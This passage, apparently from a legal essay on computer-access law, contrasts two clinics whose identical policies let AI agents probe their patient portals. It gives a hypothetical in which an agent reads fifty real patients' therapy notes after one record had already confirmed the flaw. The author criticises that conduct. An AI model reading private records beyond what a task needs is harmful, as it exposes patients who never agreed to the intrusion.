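### Fifty invented patients and fifty real ones

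Grimmelmann compares the Morris worm with an identical worm that someone installs because the computer's owner asked for a security audit. The owner's request is the only difference, and it makes the second worm authorized. The owner's words are the same in the next two cases, which differ in whose records the agent reads.

Two clinics publish identical policies. Each authorizes anyone, expressly including people who use AI agents, to test its patient portal and to open as many as fifty records to show how far a flaw reaches. An agent finds the same flaw in both portals and opens fifty records in each. The first clinic's portal contains records of invented patients, created for testing, while the second contains notes from real patients' therapy sessions.

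Neither clinic could reasonably call the access unauthorized under the CFAA, because each controls its portal and permitted exactly what the agent did. The second clinic might still have trouble under health privacy law. The agent wronged nobody at the first clinic. At the second, one record was enough to confirm the flaw, but the agent read forty-nine more patients' therapy notes to measure how far the flaw extended. The patients had not agreed to that, so the agent should have stopped after the first record, even though the clinic's policy let it continue.
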